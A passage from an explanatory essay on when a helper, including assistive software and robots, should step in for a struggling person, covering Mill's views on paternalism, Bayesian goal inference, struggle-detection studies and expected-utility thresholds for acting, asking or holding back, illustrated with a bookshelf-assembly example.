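If all four are true, the helper may override the refusal for the person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines this kind of action more strictly than the psychologists do, requiring that it interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the helper believes it will benefit them. Pulling a panel out of someone's hands meets this definition, but passing them a better cup hardly does.

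The standard test case comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". A similar case in the bookshelf example might be a person about to drill into a wall where the helper knows there is a live cable.

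All four premises seem to hold in Mill's bridge example, but the man there hasn't refused anything. He might object to a stranger grabbing him, but he would be grateful once he learned the bridge was unsafe. Mill takes the gratitude, rather than the objection, to show what the man wants. The example therefore supports acting without consent when there is no time to get it, which is very different from overriding an informed refusal.

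The second premise is weaker if the bridge is only risky. Mill argues that only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him cross. A helper may well know more than the person about bridges, cables or panels, but seldom knows better than they do how much a crooked shelf bothers them.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between weak and strong paternalism. Suppose a driver cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't wear a seat belt. A weak paternalist would make the driver wear one, because the driver has chosen a poor way of getting what they want. A motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in their hair than be safer hasn't made that mistake, so only a strong paternalist would make them wear a helmet.

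A refusal also casts doubt on the first premise. Mill says that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what they chose is desirable to them, or at least bearable. So when someone turns down help, the helper should be less confident that it would do any good. Being overruled may also be bad in itself. If making one's own decisions is part of a good life, help that takes a decision away has to do enough good to make up for it. That is probably true of keeping someone out of the river but not of fitting a panel straight.

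### Soft and hard paternalism

Disagreement about the fourth premise is mostly about how free and informed a refusal has to be before a helper must respect it. Soft paternalists think a helper may interfere only when the person's choice isn't substantially voluntary (Arneson 1998, *Paternalism*), for instance because the person doesn't know the facts or isn't thinking clearly. Hard paternalists think interference is sometimes justified even when the choice is free and informed.

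The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy changes Mill's bridge example to separate soft from hard paternalism. The man at the bridge speaks only Japanese, so the passer-by can't explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would stop him for long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is dangerous, and would let him go if he does and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes prevent him from crossing even then.

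Mill makes exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. By that standard, an adult could overrule Benjamin about the chocolate. An eager helper could misuse the exception for absorbed people to dismiss any refusal, since someone on their third try at fitting a panel is certainly absorbed and may well be angry. But Mill is describing people who can't fully use their judgement, and most people who swear while assembling furniture still can.

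Hard paternalists can find support in Mill's work. He denies that people should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because that choice would end all their later ones. If protecting people's future freedom justifies overruling them there, it might also justify keeping them from drugs that destroy the mind. People might also agree to some interference in advance, knowing that they tend to neglect their own future. Victoria University of Wellington's *Little helpers* quotes Martin's example of a friend who is trying to quit smoking and asks for a cigarette. If that friend said last week, "Don't give me one, even if I beg," refusing now respects their earlier decision.

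Opponents can reply that helpers who are wrong about someone's good often feel as certain as those who are right. Even if overriding a refusal would occasionally do good, a general policy of allowing it could do more harm than ruling it out. Dworkin, in an essay also titled *Paternalism*, points out that such arguments about consequences can establish only a presumption against interference. To rule it out completely, opponents need Mill's other argument, that free choice is valuable in itself. Many followers of Kant similarly hold that it is wrong to deny adults the right to make their own decisions, however mistaken those decisions seem.

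For everyday help, soft paternalism seems the better guide. Hard paternalism is easiest to justify when someone risks death or a permanent loss of freedom, and everyday mistakes, such as building a bookshelf badly, rarely lead to either. A helper who thinks someone is making a mistake also usually has milder options. Mill allows advice and persuasion. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend "nudges", which change how choices are presented without removing any of them, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. Leaving the right screwdriver next to someone's hand is a similar influence that they can easily ignore.

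### What the helper has to estimate

A helper mainly has to estimate whether the person would accept the help if they knew what the helper knows. This test covers the cup with the hole and the unsafe bridge, where people would change their minds once they heard the facts. It also accounts for much of whether the help would benefit them, because people generally know what they care about. A helper can often check whether someone would accept help by asking them, which is not true of whether they would benefit.

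The helper still needs a rough idea of how much the person stands to gain or lose, because misjudging whether someone wants a screwdriver matters much less than misjudging whether they want to be rescued. The helper also needs to consider benefit separately from what the person wants when the help would harm them, as with the friend who asks for a cigarette. The helper can decline without forcing anything on the friend.

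Need matters mostly as evidence that a person wants help and would benefit from it. Someone who can't go on alone is more likely to accept help and usually has more to gain from it. But an assistant should still help the hurried expert, who doesn't need it, and should leave the climber alone even though the climber is stuck.

Need alone justifies helping when serious harm is close, there is no time to ask (or the person can't answer), and the helper has no reason to think they would refuse. If the bookshelf starts to topple onto the person, the helper should catch it, because almost anyone would want that. This justification ends with the emergency. Once the shelf is upright again, the person can say what they want, which may be to go back to fitting the panel alone.

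## Working out what a struggling person is trying to do

To judge whether someone would accept help, a helper needs some idea of what they are trying to do. After three failed tries with the same panel, the person at the bookshelf may want the shelf up quickly, may want to work it out alone, or may only be testing the fit. Suppose they now put the panel down and look round the room. Someone in a hurry might well do this to look for help. Someone who wants to work alone is less likely to, though they might if they had lost the instructions, and someone testing the fit has little reason to stop.

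Bayes' rule gives the amount by which this new evidence should change the helper's mind:

P(goal | action) = P(goal) × P(action | goal) ÷ P(action)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the helper gave to a goal before seeing the action. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The helper multiplies the two for each goal, then divides by the total, P(action), so that the results add up to 1. Each result is a posterior, the probability of that goal in light of the action. With made-up numbers:

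| What the person wants | Prior | Likelihood of stopping to look round | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | After a second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf up quickly | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| To work it out alone | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| To test the fit | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The likelihoods don't have to add up to 1, because each describes a different kind of person. Only their ratios matter. Someone in a hurry is three times as likely to look round as someone who wants to work alone, so a single look changes the odds between those two goals from even to three to one. Whether 0.64 is high enough to act on depends on a threshold, which depends on how bad each mistake would be.

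The last column needs some caution because it applies the same likelihoods again when the person looks round a second time, which is correct only if the two looks are independent once the goal is fixed. Often they aren't. Someone who has lost a screwdriver will keep looking until they find it, whatever they want from the shelf. If the second look just continues the first, it is equally likely under all three goals, and the probability stays at 0.64. The right answer is probably between 0.64 and 0.87. An app that counted a new look every second would put the probability above 99 percent after five seconds, even though the person had turned their head only once.

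The prior can also matter more than the evidence. A flatmate who has watched this person refuse help with every piece of furniture might start with a probability of 0.05 for wanting the shelf up quickly, 0.80 for working alone and 0.15 for testing. After the same look round the room, the flatmate should give only 0.15 to wanting it up quickly. Bayes' rule also divides the probability only among the goals the helper has thought of, so the helper can't use it to discover a goal they left out, such as looking for the cat.

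### Where the likelihoods come from

A program needs a way to calculate its likelihoods, and the usual method is inverse planning. The program works out what a person would do to reach each possible goal, then checks which goal best fits what the person did. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, use a common version in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−cost/T), where cost is that of the lowest-cost plan beginning with that action and T sets how often people stray from the lowest-cost plan. Suppose T is 1, each step has a cost of 1, and a person can choose between a move that leads to the goal in four steps and one that takes five. The probability of choosing the shorter route is then about 73 percent.

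Their program estimated which of four gems a person was trying to reach while working with a robot in a maze, where some of the gems were behind locked doors. It gave each gem a weight, multiplied that weight by the probability of each new action if the person were trying to reach that gem, and rescaled the weights into probabilities. In 20 scenarios, these probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with the judgements of human observers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both the observers and the program identified the right gem sooner when they also had the person's instructions to the robot.

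### When the person makes mistakes

Struggling people's goals are harder to infer because most models of this kind assume that people act fairly competently. The formula allows for random slips but not for a bad plan. For example, someone might tighten every screw in the frame before sliding in the back panel, which then no longer fits. A human onlooker would recognize the mistake, but the model would raise the probability that the person wanted a bookshelf with no back. It could also treat three failed tries at inserting a panel as strong evidence of testing, since a competent person who wanted the panel in would have succeeded by now.

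*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) showed this error in a maze with three gems, where each key opens only one door. In one sequence, a character who wants the red gem uses up a key on the first door instead of collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck at the second door. People watching recognized the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they knew the character could no longer reach it. At that same moment, the standard model's probability for the red gem fell and its probability for the yellow gem rose, because the yellow gem was now the only one the character could reach without a key.

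*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to infer a person's goal even when they plan badly. It models the person as a planner that looks only a limited distance ahead, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Like a person, this planner can reach a dead end because it didn't think far enough ahead. To infer the goal, the program keeps a collection of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the person acts, it extends the plans and gives less weight to guesses that no longer fit.

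Eight people judged ten sequences in this kind of maze, six of which included detours or failures. The program's probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard model. In one sequence, the character turned back to fetch a second key. After this, both the people and the program gave a higher probability to the character wanting the blue gem, which was behind two doors. The standard model still gave the yellow gem a higher probability, because it allowed for the character turning back to undo a slip.

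The gain in accuracy is less clear than the gain in resemblance to people. Three quarters of the way through a maze sequence, the program ranked the true goal first 74 percent of the time. The standard model scored 33 percent, no better than guessing among three gems, but this was because it couldn't finish its calculations on a problem that large. A version that had the sequences in advance scored 80 percent. The 2020 program also did reasonably well when five people played the puzzles themselves, ranking their goals first 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent when they spelled words with blocks.

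Alanqary and colleagues extended the model to cover slips and muddled goals as well as bad plans. If someone trying to spell "pear" stacks the letters as "paer", people still recognize the intended word, while the standard model gives "reap" a higher probability because it takes fewer moves. The extended model's correlations with human judgements were 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, but simpler models did slightly better in maze sequences where the only mistakes were slips. So the extension is mostly useful when someone has a bad plan or has confused the goal, which is also when they are most likely to need help.

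All of these experiments gave the observer a short list of possible end results, such as three gems or five words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that real goals are far more numerous and that smaller goals serve larger ones. This limitation is serious in the bookshelf example, where a program could identify with certainty that the panel belongs in the top slot and still be unable to determine whether to help put it there.

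### Combining actions with words

People also talk while they work, and a helper can treat their words as evidence too. Suppose the person at the bookshelf looks round the room and then says, "Right, one more go." If someone in a hurry would say this with probability 0.1, someone who wants to work alone with probability 0.3, and someone testing the fit with probability 0.2, then the probability that the person wants the shelf up quickly falls from 0.64 to 0.41.

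*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that infers a person's goal from both their actions and their words. CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan in mind, carries out their own part, and may put some of the plan into words. A large language model estimates how probable those words would be under each plan. CLIPS multiplies this by the probability of the person's actions to work out how likely each goal is. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that are still possible.

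In a simulated household, for example, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives without saying how many. Since there are three plates, the person probably wants three of each. CLIPS can also help before it knows the person's goal. In one maze problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door without saying which of the two they mean, and CLIPS chooses the one that leads to both gems the person might want.

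The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 household problems and compared it with versions that used only actions or only words. The table gives the average probability each version assigned to the true goal.

| Evidence | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Both (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |

A hundred people who judged the maze problems averaged 0.67. A perfect score was impossible because some problems left more than one goal open. Better inference also led to faster help. In the maze, plans were 26 percent longer with words alone than with words and actions together, and 68 percent longer with actions alone.

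These results are impressive for an assistant that already has a request to interpret. But the person in every problem had asked for something, so the results don't show that CLIPS could infer whether a silent person wants help.

### Mistaking inaction for evidence

An assistant that reasons about a joint plan uses a model to predict what both it and the person would do for each goal. If it hasn't acted yet and infers the goal from what both have done, it will treat its own inaction as evidence and mistakenly favor goals for which its help is unnecessary.

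Suppose a robot at the bookshelf starts from the original priors. Under its model, a helper would stand idle for ten seconds with probability 0.2 if the person wanted the shelf up quickly, and 0.9 if they wanted to work alone or were testing the fit. The robot has been idle for ten seconds because it hasn't decided what to do. If it updates on this idleness using Bayes' rule, the probability that the person wants the shelf up quickly drops from 0.30 to 0.09, and to 0.02 after another ten seconds. The person may have done nothing informative in that time, but the robot becomes less inclined to help because it treated its own indecision as evidence of what the person wants.

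Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this in CLIPS by treating the assistant's actions as interventions. The assistant chose them without knowing the person's goal, so they can't be evidence of it. CLIPS tracks how its actions change the surroundings, but updates its estimate of the goal only from what the person does and says. In the bookshelf example, the probability would stay at 0.30. The program Ying and colleagues built counts both parties' actions as evidence, which is reasonable for an outside observer.

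Human helpers may make a similar mistake. Someone who has stayed on the sofa through a builder's three failed tries can start to feel that they would have got up by now if the problem were serious. The builder's silence is legitimate evidence because, unlike the helper's inaction, it is something the builder does. But it is often weak evidence, since many people who want help avoid asking for it.

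### Telling whether someone is stuck

An assistant has to estimate what a person wants separately from whether they are stuck. Someone in a hurry may be almost finished, and someone who wants to work alone may have been stuck for ten minutes and be enjoying it.

Elapsed time is the simplest sign, but its meaning depends on experience. *EvoStruggle* (Feng, Wray and Mayol-Cuevas, 2025) recorded 76 people tying knots, folding origami, solving tangram puzzles or shuffling cards, with five attempts at each task. Struggling took up 60 percent of the time in early attempts and 24 percent in later ones. Ten slow minutes are therefore normal for someone assembling their first bookshelf, but suggest a problem if it is their fifth. The meaning of repeated attempts also depends on the task. Someone who retries a knot is often struggling, whereas shuffling cards again is a normal part of playing cards.

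Even people disagree about who is struggling. In *Are you Struggling?*, Feng, Wray and colleagues (2024) had an expert and groups of online workers judge whether people were struggling in ten-second clips of them assembling pipes, pitching tents or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The workers' most common answer matched the expert's in 81 percent of the pipe clips, 72 percent of the tent clips and 84 percent of the puzzle clips. The best programs did about as well, matching the expert in 79, 70 and 88 percent. The programs relied on movement and did much worse with a single frame.

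Later programs can detect struggle as it happens. In *From Detection to Anticipation*, Feng, Wray and Mayol-Cuevas (2025) tested programs on the EvoStruggle videos, using a score on which guessing gets about 50 and a perfect detector gets 100. Their best program scored between 74 and 83 at live detection, and between 69 and 81 at predicting struggle up to two seconds ahead. On a kind of activity missing from its training, its detection score fell to between 55 and 71. An app with no training on furniture would probably score in this lower range. It would also miss someone who calmly screws a panel in backwards, because people can make mistakes without struggling.

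A fairly accurate detector can still raise many false alarms. Ellemose, Wanner and colleagues (2026), in *The Frustrometer*, recorded the gaze, mouse movements, heart rate and skin conductance of 14 people answering questions about interactive charts. They then trained programs on data from ten of them to sort five-second stretches into "stuck" and "on track", using equal numbers of each. The program with the best balance of precision and detection was right 70 percent of the time and caught 93 percent of the stuck stretches, which implies that it also flagged about half of the on-track stretches. Another program with the same accuracy caught only 75 percent of the stuck stretches but, by the same arithmetic, flagged about 36 percent of the on-track ones.

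In ordinary use, most alarms would be false, because people are stuck much less than half of the time. The participants were stuck for 13 percent of their time on the tasks. Out of 100 stretches, the more sensitive program would flag 12 of the 13 stuck ones. If it also flagged half of the other 87, only about one alarm in five would be correct. This estimate is rough because many of those 87 would be stretches of uncertainty or exploration, which the programs had trouble telling apart from the other two states.

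Current systems can keep false alarms rare, but those that do still seem to miss a lot. The ProAgent system in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* watches live video and decides when to step in, a broader task than detecting that someone is stuck. Given only a general role, it responded at the wrong moment 0.18 times a minute, compared with 1.32 for GPT-6 and 1.53 for Claude. But its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, was only 33 out of 100, rising to 42 when the researchers specified what kind of help to give. With so few false alarms, most of its errors were presumably misses.

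More sensors may help, although *The Frustrometer* found that mouse movements alone worked almost as well as all the signals together. Gaze is informative, but *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) points out that the same pattern of eye movements can come from confusion, checking, familiarity, tiredness or a deliberate way of reading. It recommends that an assistant treat its interpretation as a hypothesis and check it with the user.

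Even a perfect method for detecting when people are stuck would not show whether they want help. In the study by Ellemose and colleagues, an observer decided from recordings when each participant was stuck, and a second observer who checked a sample agreed about 66 percent of the time. Participants did report more frustration on tasks where they had been stuck for longer, but the typical correlation was only 0.32. Except when someone asked for a hint, the researchers don't know whether participants would have agreed that they were stuck or whether they needed help.

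## Choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing

A helper with a good guess about what a struggling person wants still has to decide what to do. In the bookshelf example, the probability that the person wanted the shelf up quickly was 0.30 before they looked round the room, 0.64 after one look and as much as 0.87 after a second. Horvitz worked out a rule for turning such a probability into a choice when he designed LookOut, the email program that helped people arrange meetings. The helper calculates the expected utility of each option and chooses the option with the highest.

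Suppose first that the helper can only act or hold back, and that the person either wants the help or doesn't. That gives four outcomes, to which Horvitz assigns utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. These are made-up values for the bookshelf:

| | The person wants help | The person doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| The helper acts | 1 | 0 |
| The helper holds back | 0.3 | 1 |

Withholding wanted help scores 0.3 and not 0 because the person will probably get the panel in eventually. If p is the probability that the person wants help, then:

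Expected utility of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Expected utility of holding back = p × 0.3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.7p

The two are equal when p = 1 − 0.7p, so p = 1 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.59. The helper should act if p is above this threshold and hold back if it is below.

The same threshold can be written in a more general way. If the person wants help, acting gains 0.7 compared with holding back (1 − 0.3). If they don't, acting loses 1 (1 − 0). Acting is the better choice when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, which is the same as saying that p is above this value:

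Threshold = loss from unwanted help ÷ (loss from unwanted help + gain from wanted help)

The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If unwanted help does nine times as much harm as wanted help does good, the threshold is 0.9. If the bookshelf is toppling onto someone, the gain might be a hundred times the loss, so the helper should catch it even if there is only a 1 percent chance that the person wants them to.

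### Adding a question

A helper who can speak has a third option, which is to ask "Want a hand with that?" and follow the person's answer. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.85 if the person wants help, because they get it a little late, and 0.7 if they don't, because they are interrupted before being left alone.

Expected utility of asking = p × 0.85 + (1 − p) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.15p

Asking is as good as holding back when 0.7 + 0.15p = 1 − 0.7p, so p = 0.3 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.35. It is as good as acting when 0.7 + 0.15p = p, so p = 0.7 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.82. The helper should therefore hold back below 0.35, ask between 0.35 and 0.82, and act above that. If the three bookshelf probabilities were probabilities that the person wants help, the results would be:

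| Probability | Holding back | Asking | Acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.30 | Hold back |
| 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.64 | Ask |
| 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.87 | Act |

Asking makes the most difference in the middle row. A helper who couldn't ask would have to act there, because 0.64 is above the 0.59 threshold, and would be wrong more than a third of the time.

Doctors had a similar rule before software designers did. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the first, treat immediately above the second, and run a test in between. The thresholds depend partly on how reliable and risky the test is.

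In some cases, asking is never the best option. Suppose the person is balancing the panel on one knee and is likely to drop it if anyone speaks, so asking when they don't want help scores only 0.2. The expected utility of asking is then 0.2 + 0.65p. This is higher than holding back only when p is above 0.593, and higher than acting only when p is below 0.571. No probability meets both conditions, so the single threshold of 0.59 applies again.

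It takes a very unwelcome question to produce this result. With the other values unchanged, asking is best for at least some probabilities as long as it scores more than about 0.21 with someone who doesn't want help. At 0.3, though, it is already best only between 0.56 and 0.67. (Both utilities for asking are rough summaries of what happens after the person answers. Working out what a question is worth from the possible answers takes a separate calculation.)

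The method extends to any number of options. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares four for software: staying silent, asking, assisting with something the user can reject (such as a draft), and acting. At the bookshelf, the helper might steady the frame while the person fits the panel. If that scores 0.9 when the person wants help and 0.6 when they don't, it is the best choice when the probability that they want help is between 0.67 and 0.86. Without this option, the helper would offer help in the lower part of that range and intervene in the upper part.

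### Attention and hurry

The thresholds change with the situation because the utilities do, and Horvitz gives three examples. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating more deeply on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. A bigger screen lowers it, because an unneeded calendar is less likely to cover what the user is looking at. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because going without wanted help becomes worse.

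The effects are a bit less obvious with a third option. The table shows them when one or two of the bookshelf utilities change at a time. The helper should ask whenever the probability falls between the two thresholds.

| Situation | What changes | Hold back below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | Nothing | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Guests arrive at six | Withholding wanted help falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
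| Guests arrive at six and talking slows the person down | As above, and asking someone who wants help falls from 0.85 to 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| The person is concentrating hard | Unwanted help falls from 0 to −0.5, and asking someone who doesn't want help falls from 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| The help is easy to undo | Unwanted help rises from 0 to 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Hurry alone makes the helper readier to speak up but no readier to act without asking, since the upper threshold compares only asking with acting. It takes a cost to the conversation itself, as in the third row, to justify skipping the question. The last row agrees with *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which suggests that an assistant may do best to act directly on a request if the user can easily correct it afterwards. (The −0.5 in the fourth row just means "worse than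 before". Zero has no special meaning on a utility scale.)

### What LookOut did with its thresholds

Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from which messages led users to open the calendar themselves. It used the text of each email to estimate how likely the user was to want the calendar, then compared that estimate with two thresholds.

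LookOut waited if its estimate was below the lower threshold, asked if it was between the two, and acted if it was above the upper one. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If nobody answered, the character stayed for a while, longer if the estimate was high, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own, or ignore utilities and set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a directly chosen threshold still implies some set of utilities. For example, if the only choice is between acting and doing nothing, a threshold of 0.9 implies that an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a wanted one is good.

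LookOut also timed its help. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that they generally took longer over longer messages, though the increase levelled off. LookOut delayed its help accordingly, because someone who wants an appointment drafted may still want to finish reading first. In the bookshelf example, this might mean waiting to offer help until the person puts the panel down.

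Horvitz reports these timing measurements but no comparison of people working with and without LookOut. The paper explains the rule well and shows that a working program can use it, but it isn't evidence that the program's users were better off.

### From wanting the shelf up to wanting help

Horvitz writes p as the probability that the user has a "goal". The word is narrower here than it was for the person at the bookshelf. LookOut's classifier separated messages for which the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar from other messages, so the "goal" was the desire for the service. For email, little goes wrong if a designer treats wanting to do something as wanting help with it, since hardly anyone who wants to check a date minds the calendar opening.

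A person assembling furniture can want the result without wanting the help. The figures of 0.30, 0.64 and 0.87 are probabilities that the person wants the shelf up quickly, so the helper shouldn't put them straight into the rule. The helper first has to add up the chances of wanting help across all of the person's possible goals:

P(wants help) = the sum, over all goals, of P(goal) × P(wants help | goal)

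Suppose someone who wants the shelf up quickly would accept help with probability 0.9, someone who wants to work alone with probability 0.05, and someone testing the fit with probability 0.2. Before the person looks round the room, these three goals have probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, so the probability that they would accept help is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.2, or about 0.37.

| | Wants the shelf up quickly | Choice based on that figure | Wants help | Choice based on that figure |
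|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking round | 0.30 | Hold back | 0.37 | Ask |
| After one look | 0.64 | Ask | 0.62 | Ask |
| After a second look | 0.87 | Act | 0.80 | Ask |

A helper who treats being in a hurry as the same thing as wanting help is too reserved at the start, because some people testing the fit would have accepted help. The same helper is too forward at the end, because some people in a hurry would have refused it. The gaps between the chance of hurry and the chance of wanting help are small here, and slightly different numbers would have closed them, but the gap can be large for someone with an unusual attitude to help. If the flatmate knows that this person refuses help nine times out of ten even when late, being almost certain that they are in a hurry is no reason to take the panel.

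The utility of an action can also depend on the person's goal. Interrupting someone who is testing the fit probably does less harm than finishing a shelf for someone who wanted to build it alone. When the difference matters, the helper should calculate the expected utility for each goal separately and average the results.

### A rule based on skill

Ramnauth and colleagues focus instead on how much good the help would do, which they calculate from the skills of the person and the robot. They say little about how likely the person is to want help. They propose that a robot should offer help if it would benefit the person more than receiving it would burden them.

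For a task that two can share, they define skill by speed, so that someone who takes twice as long has half the skill. If s_h is the human's skill and s_r the robot's, the time the person saves is proportional to:

Utility = 1/s_h − 1/(s_h + s_r)

Suppose the person would need 20 minutes to finish the shelf alone and the robot would need 10. If their skills add up, they finish together in 6 minutes 40 seconds, saving the person 13 minutes 20 seconds. If the person is an expert who needs 4 minutes and the helper is a child who needs an hour, the help saves about 15 seconds. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that skills won't always add up like this, and two people working on one panel can get in each other's way.

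The person and the robot can't work on some tasks at the same time. The robot's help then spares the person the whole job, so the utility is proportional to 1/s_h. This formula doesn't include the robot's skill, so a robot that took three hours over a 20-minute job would score as well as one that took three minutes. That makes sense only if the person doesn't mind waiting for the result.

For a task that people repeat, Ramnauth and colleagues define skill as the proportion of attempts that succeed. The utility of helping is then s_r − s_h, the robot's skill minus the person's. If the person fits a panel on 40 percent of tries and the robot on 90 percent, the utility is 0.5. It is negative if the robot is less skilled than the person.

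They also consider deadlines. Help is worth nothing if the two of them would still finish late, and gets a bonus if it makes the difference between late and on time. (The published formula has its inequality signs the wrong way round, so that the bonus could never apply, but the explanation beside it is clear.)

Ramnauth and colleagues treat the cost of being helped as largely independent of the person's skill and the robot's skill. On a graph with those two skills as the horizontal axes, the utility of help forms a curved surface, and the cost forms a flat plane at a fixed height. The robot should offer help wherever the surface is above the plane.

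This fixed cost is the weakest part of the rule. Ramnauth and colleagues list losing the chance to improve as one of the costs, and that loss is presumably greater for a beginner than for an expert. But 1/s_h grows without limit as the person's skill approaches zero, so no fixed cost could stop a robot from offering help to a complete beginner. They warn that robots should be cautious when the person is learning or in rehabilitation, but nothing in their formulas would produce that caution.

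The rule is more useful as a supplement to Horvitz's than as a replacement, because it gives a way to estimate the gain from wanted help. Suppose unwanted help is as bad for the person as losing five minutes. When help would save 13 minutes 20 seconds, the threshold for acting is 5 ÷ (5 + 13.3), or 0.27. For the child who would save the expert 15 seconds, it is 5 ÷ (5 + 0.25), or 0.95. That seems about right, at least if saving time is the only benefit of the child's help.

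Ramnauth and colleagues illustrate the rule with imagined scenes of a lost passenger in a subway station, a home cook with either an expert robot or a clumsy one, and an elderly man whose robot has months of experience with him. They didn't test the rule with users, and they left uncertainty about skill for future work. *Designing, Developing, & Deploying Social Robots for Therapy* (Ramnauth, 2025) describes five robot deployments involving 284 families but presents none of them as a test of the rule. Ramnauth (2026) lists an expanded version, *To Help or Not to Help?*, as accepted for publication.

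Another group, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), came closest to a test in *Knowing When Not to Help*. They built a robot that estimates which places a person can reach and adjusts its help to that. When people made sandwiches with it, they felt significantly more physically engaged, and their workload didn't increase. This supports the general idea of fitting help to ability, but it doesn't test the formulas. Reach is also much easier to measure than skill at assembling furniture, yet after 20 queries the robot's map of a person's reach scored only about 0.50 for overlap with the true one, where 1 would be a perfect match.

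### Guessing the utilities

The score of 0.3 for withholding wanted help from this person is a guess. Critics of the rule can fairly object that its result is no more reliable than the guesses that go into it, even when calculated to two decimal places.

However, the guesses often don't need to be good. If the probability that the person wants help is 0.87, acting is better than holding back unless unwanted help does more than 6.7 times as much harm as wanted help does good. At 0.30, holding back is better unless that ratio is below 0.43. A helper can usually tell which side of these thresholds they are on. This is harder at 0.64, where the threshold is 1.8 and the made-up values give a ratio of 1.4, but asking is also most useful there.

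A designer who avoids utilities by telling an app to act at 80 percent confidence is still guessing at them, but without examining the guess. The designer also applies the same guess to a wobbling frame and a crooked shelf. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, call such fixed thresholds brittle because designers have to retune them for each task.

An assistant could also learn the values from experience. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a program that predicts each action's chance of success, the cost of the interaction and the risk of a critical error, and combines them into a utility. Somebody still has to decide how much each should count. The paper also proves that an assistant that tries each action only once can rank them in the wrong order. In the bookshelf example, when the probability that the person wants help is 0.64, acting is better on average than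 holding back (0.64 against 0.55). But if an app tried each once, on two different people, holding back would come out ahead 36 percent of the time, because the app would have acted on someone who didn't want help.

### Trusting the probabilities

The rule also depends on an accurate p, and programs' probability estimates are often far too high. A program is well calibrated if events it rates as 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. If a helper estimates p at 0.87 but the true value is 0.60, acting has an expected utility of 0.60, while asking has 0.79.

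Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) measured this problem in *When to Act* for a device meant to steady the movements of people with tremor or poor coordination. Their program worked from recordings of 32 people in kitchens. It used two seconds of data on gaze, hand movements and surroundings to predict which of 21 kinds of action, such as cutting or pouring, the person was about to start. It was right 40 percent of the time. Its confidence was off by about 40 percentage points on average, nearly always too high, so it must typically have been about 80 percent sure.

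The problem was surprisingly easy to fix. The researchers compared the program's confidence with its results on separate recordings and fitted a curve to convert one into the other. This reduced the average error in its confidence to about 4 points. The predictions were no more accurate than before, but the program's confidence was now a much better guide to when they could be trusted.

Gaus and colleagues then have the device act only if its confidence is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.82, for example, the device will be right at least 78 percent of the times it acts, provided that confidence values above the threshold are never off by more than 4 percentage points. They favour a high threshold because a mistaken push could throw the user off balance, whereas a device that fails to act when it should merely follows the user's own movement. Horvitz's formula also gives a high threshold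 when the loss from unwanted help is large.

The guarantee is limited because 4 points is the average error over all predictions, and the error may be larger among the most confident ones, where it matters. Correcting overconfidence also makes a program hold back more often. If its predictions are right 40 percent of the time, they will seldom justify 82 percent confidence, so it will hold back most of the time. To calibrate the probability that people want help, a designer would also need records of whether they wanted it, which are harder to get than recordings of people cutting vegetables.

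### Refusal as a right

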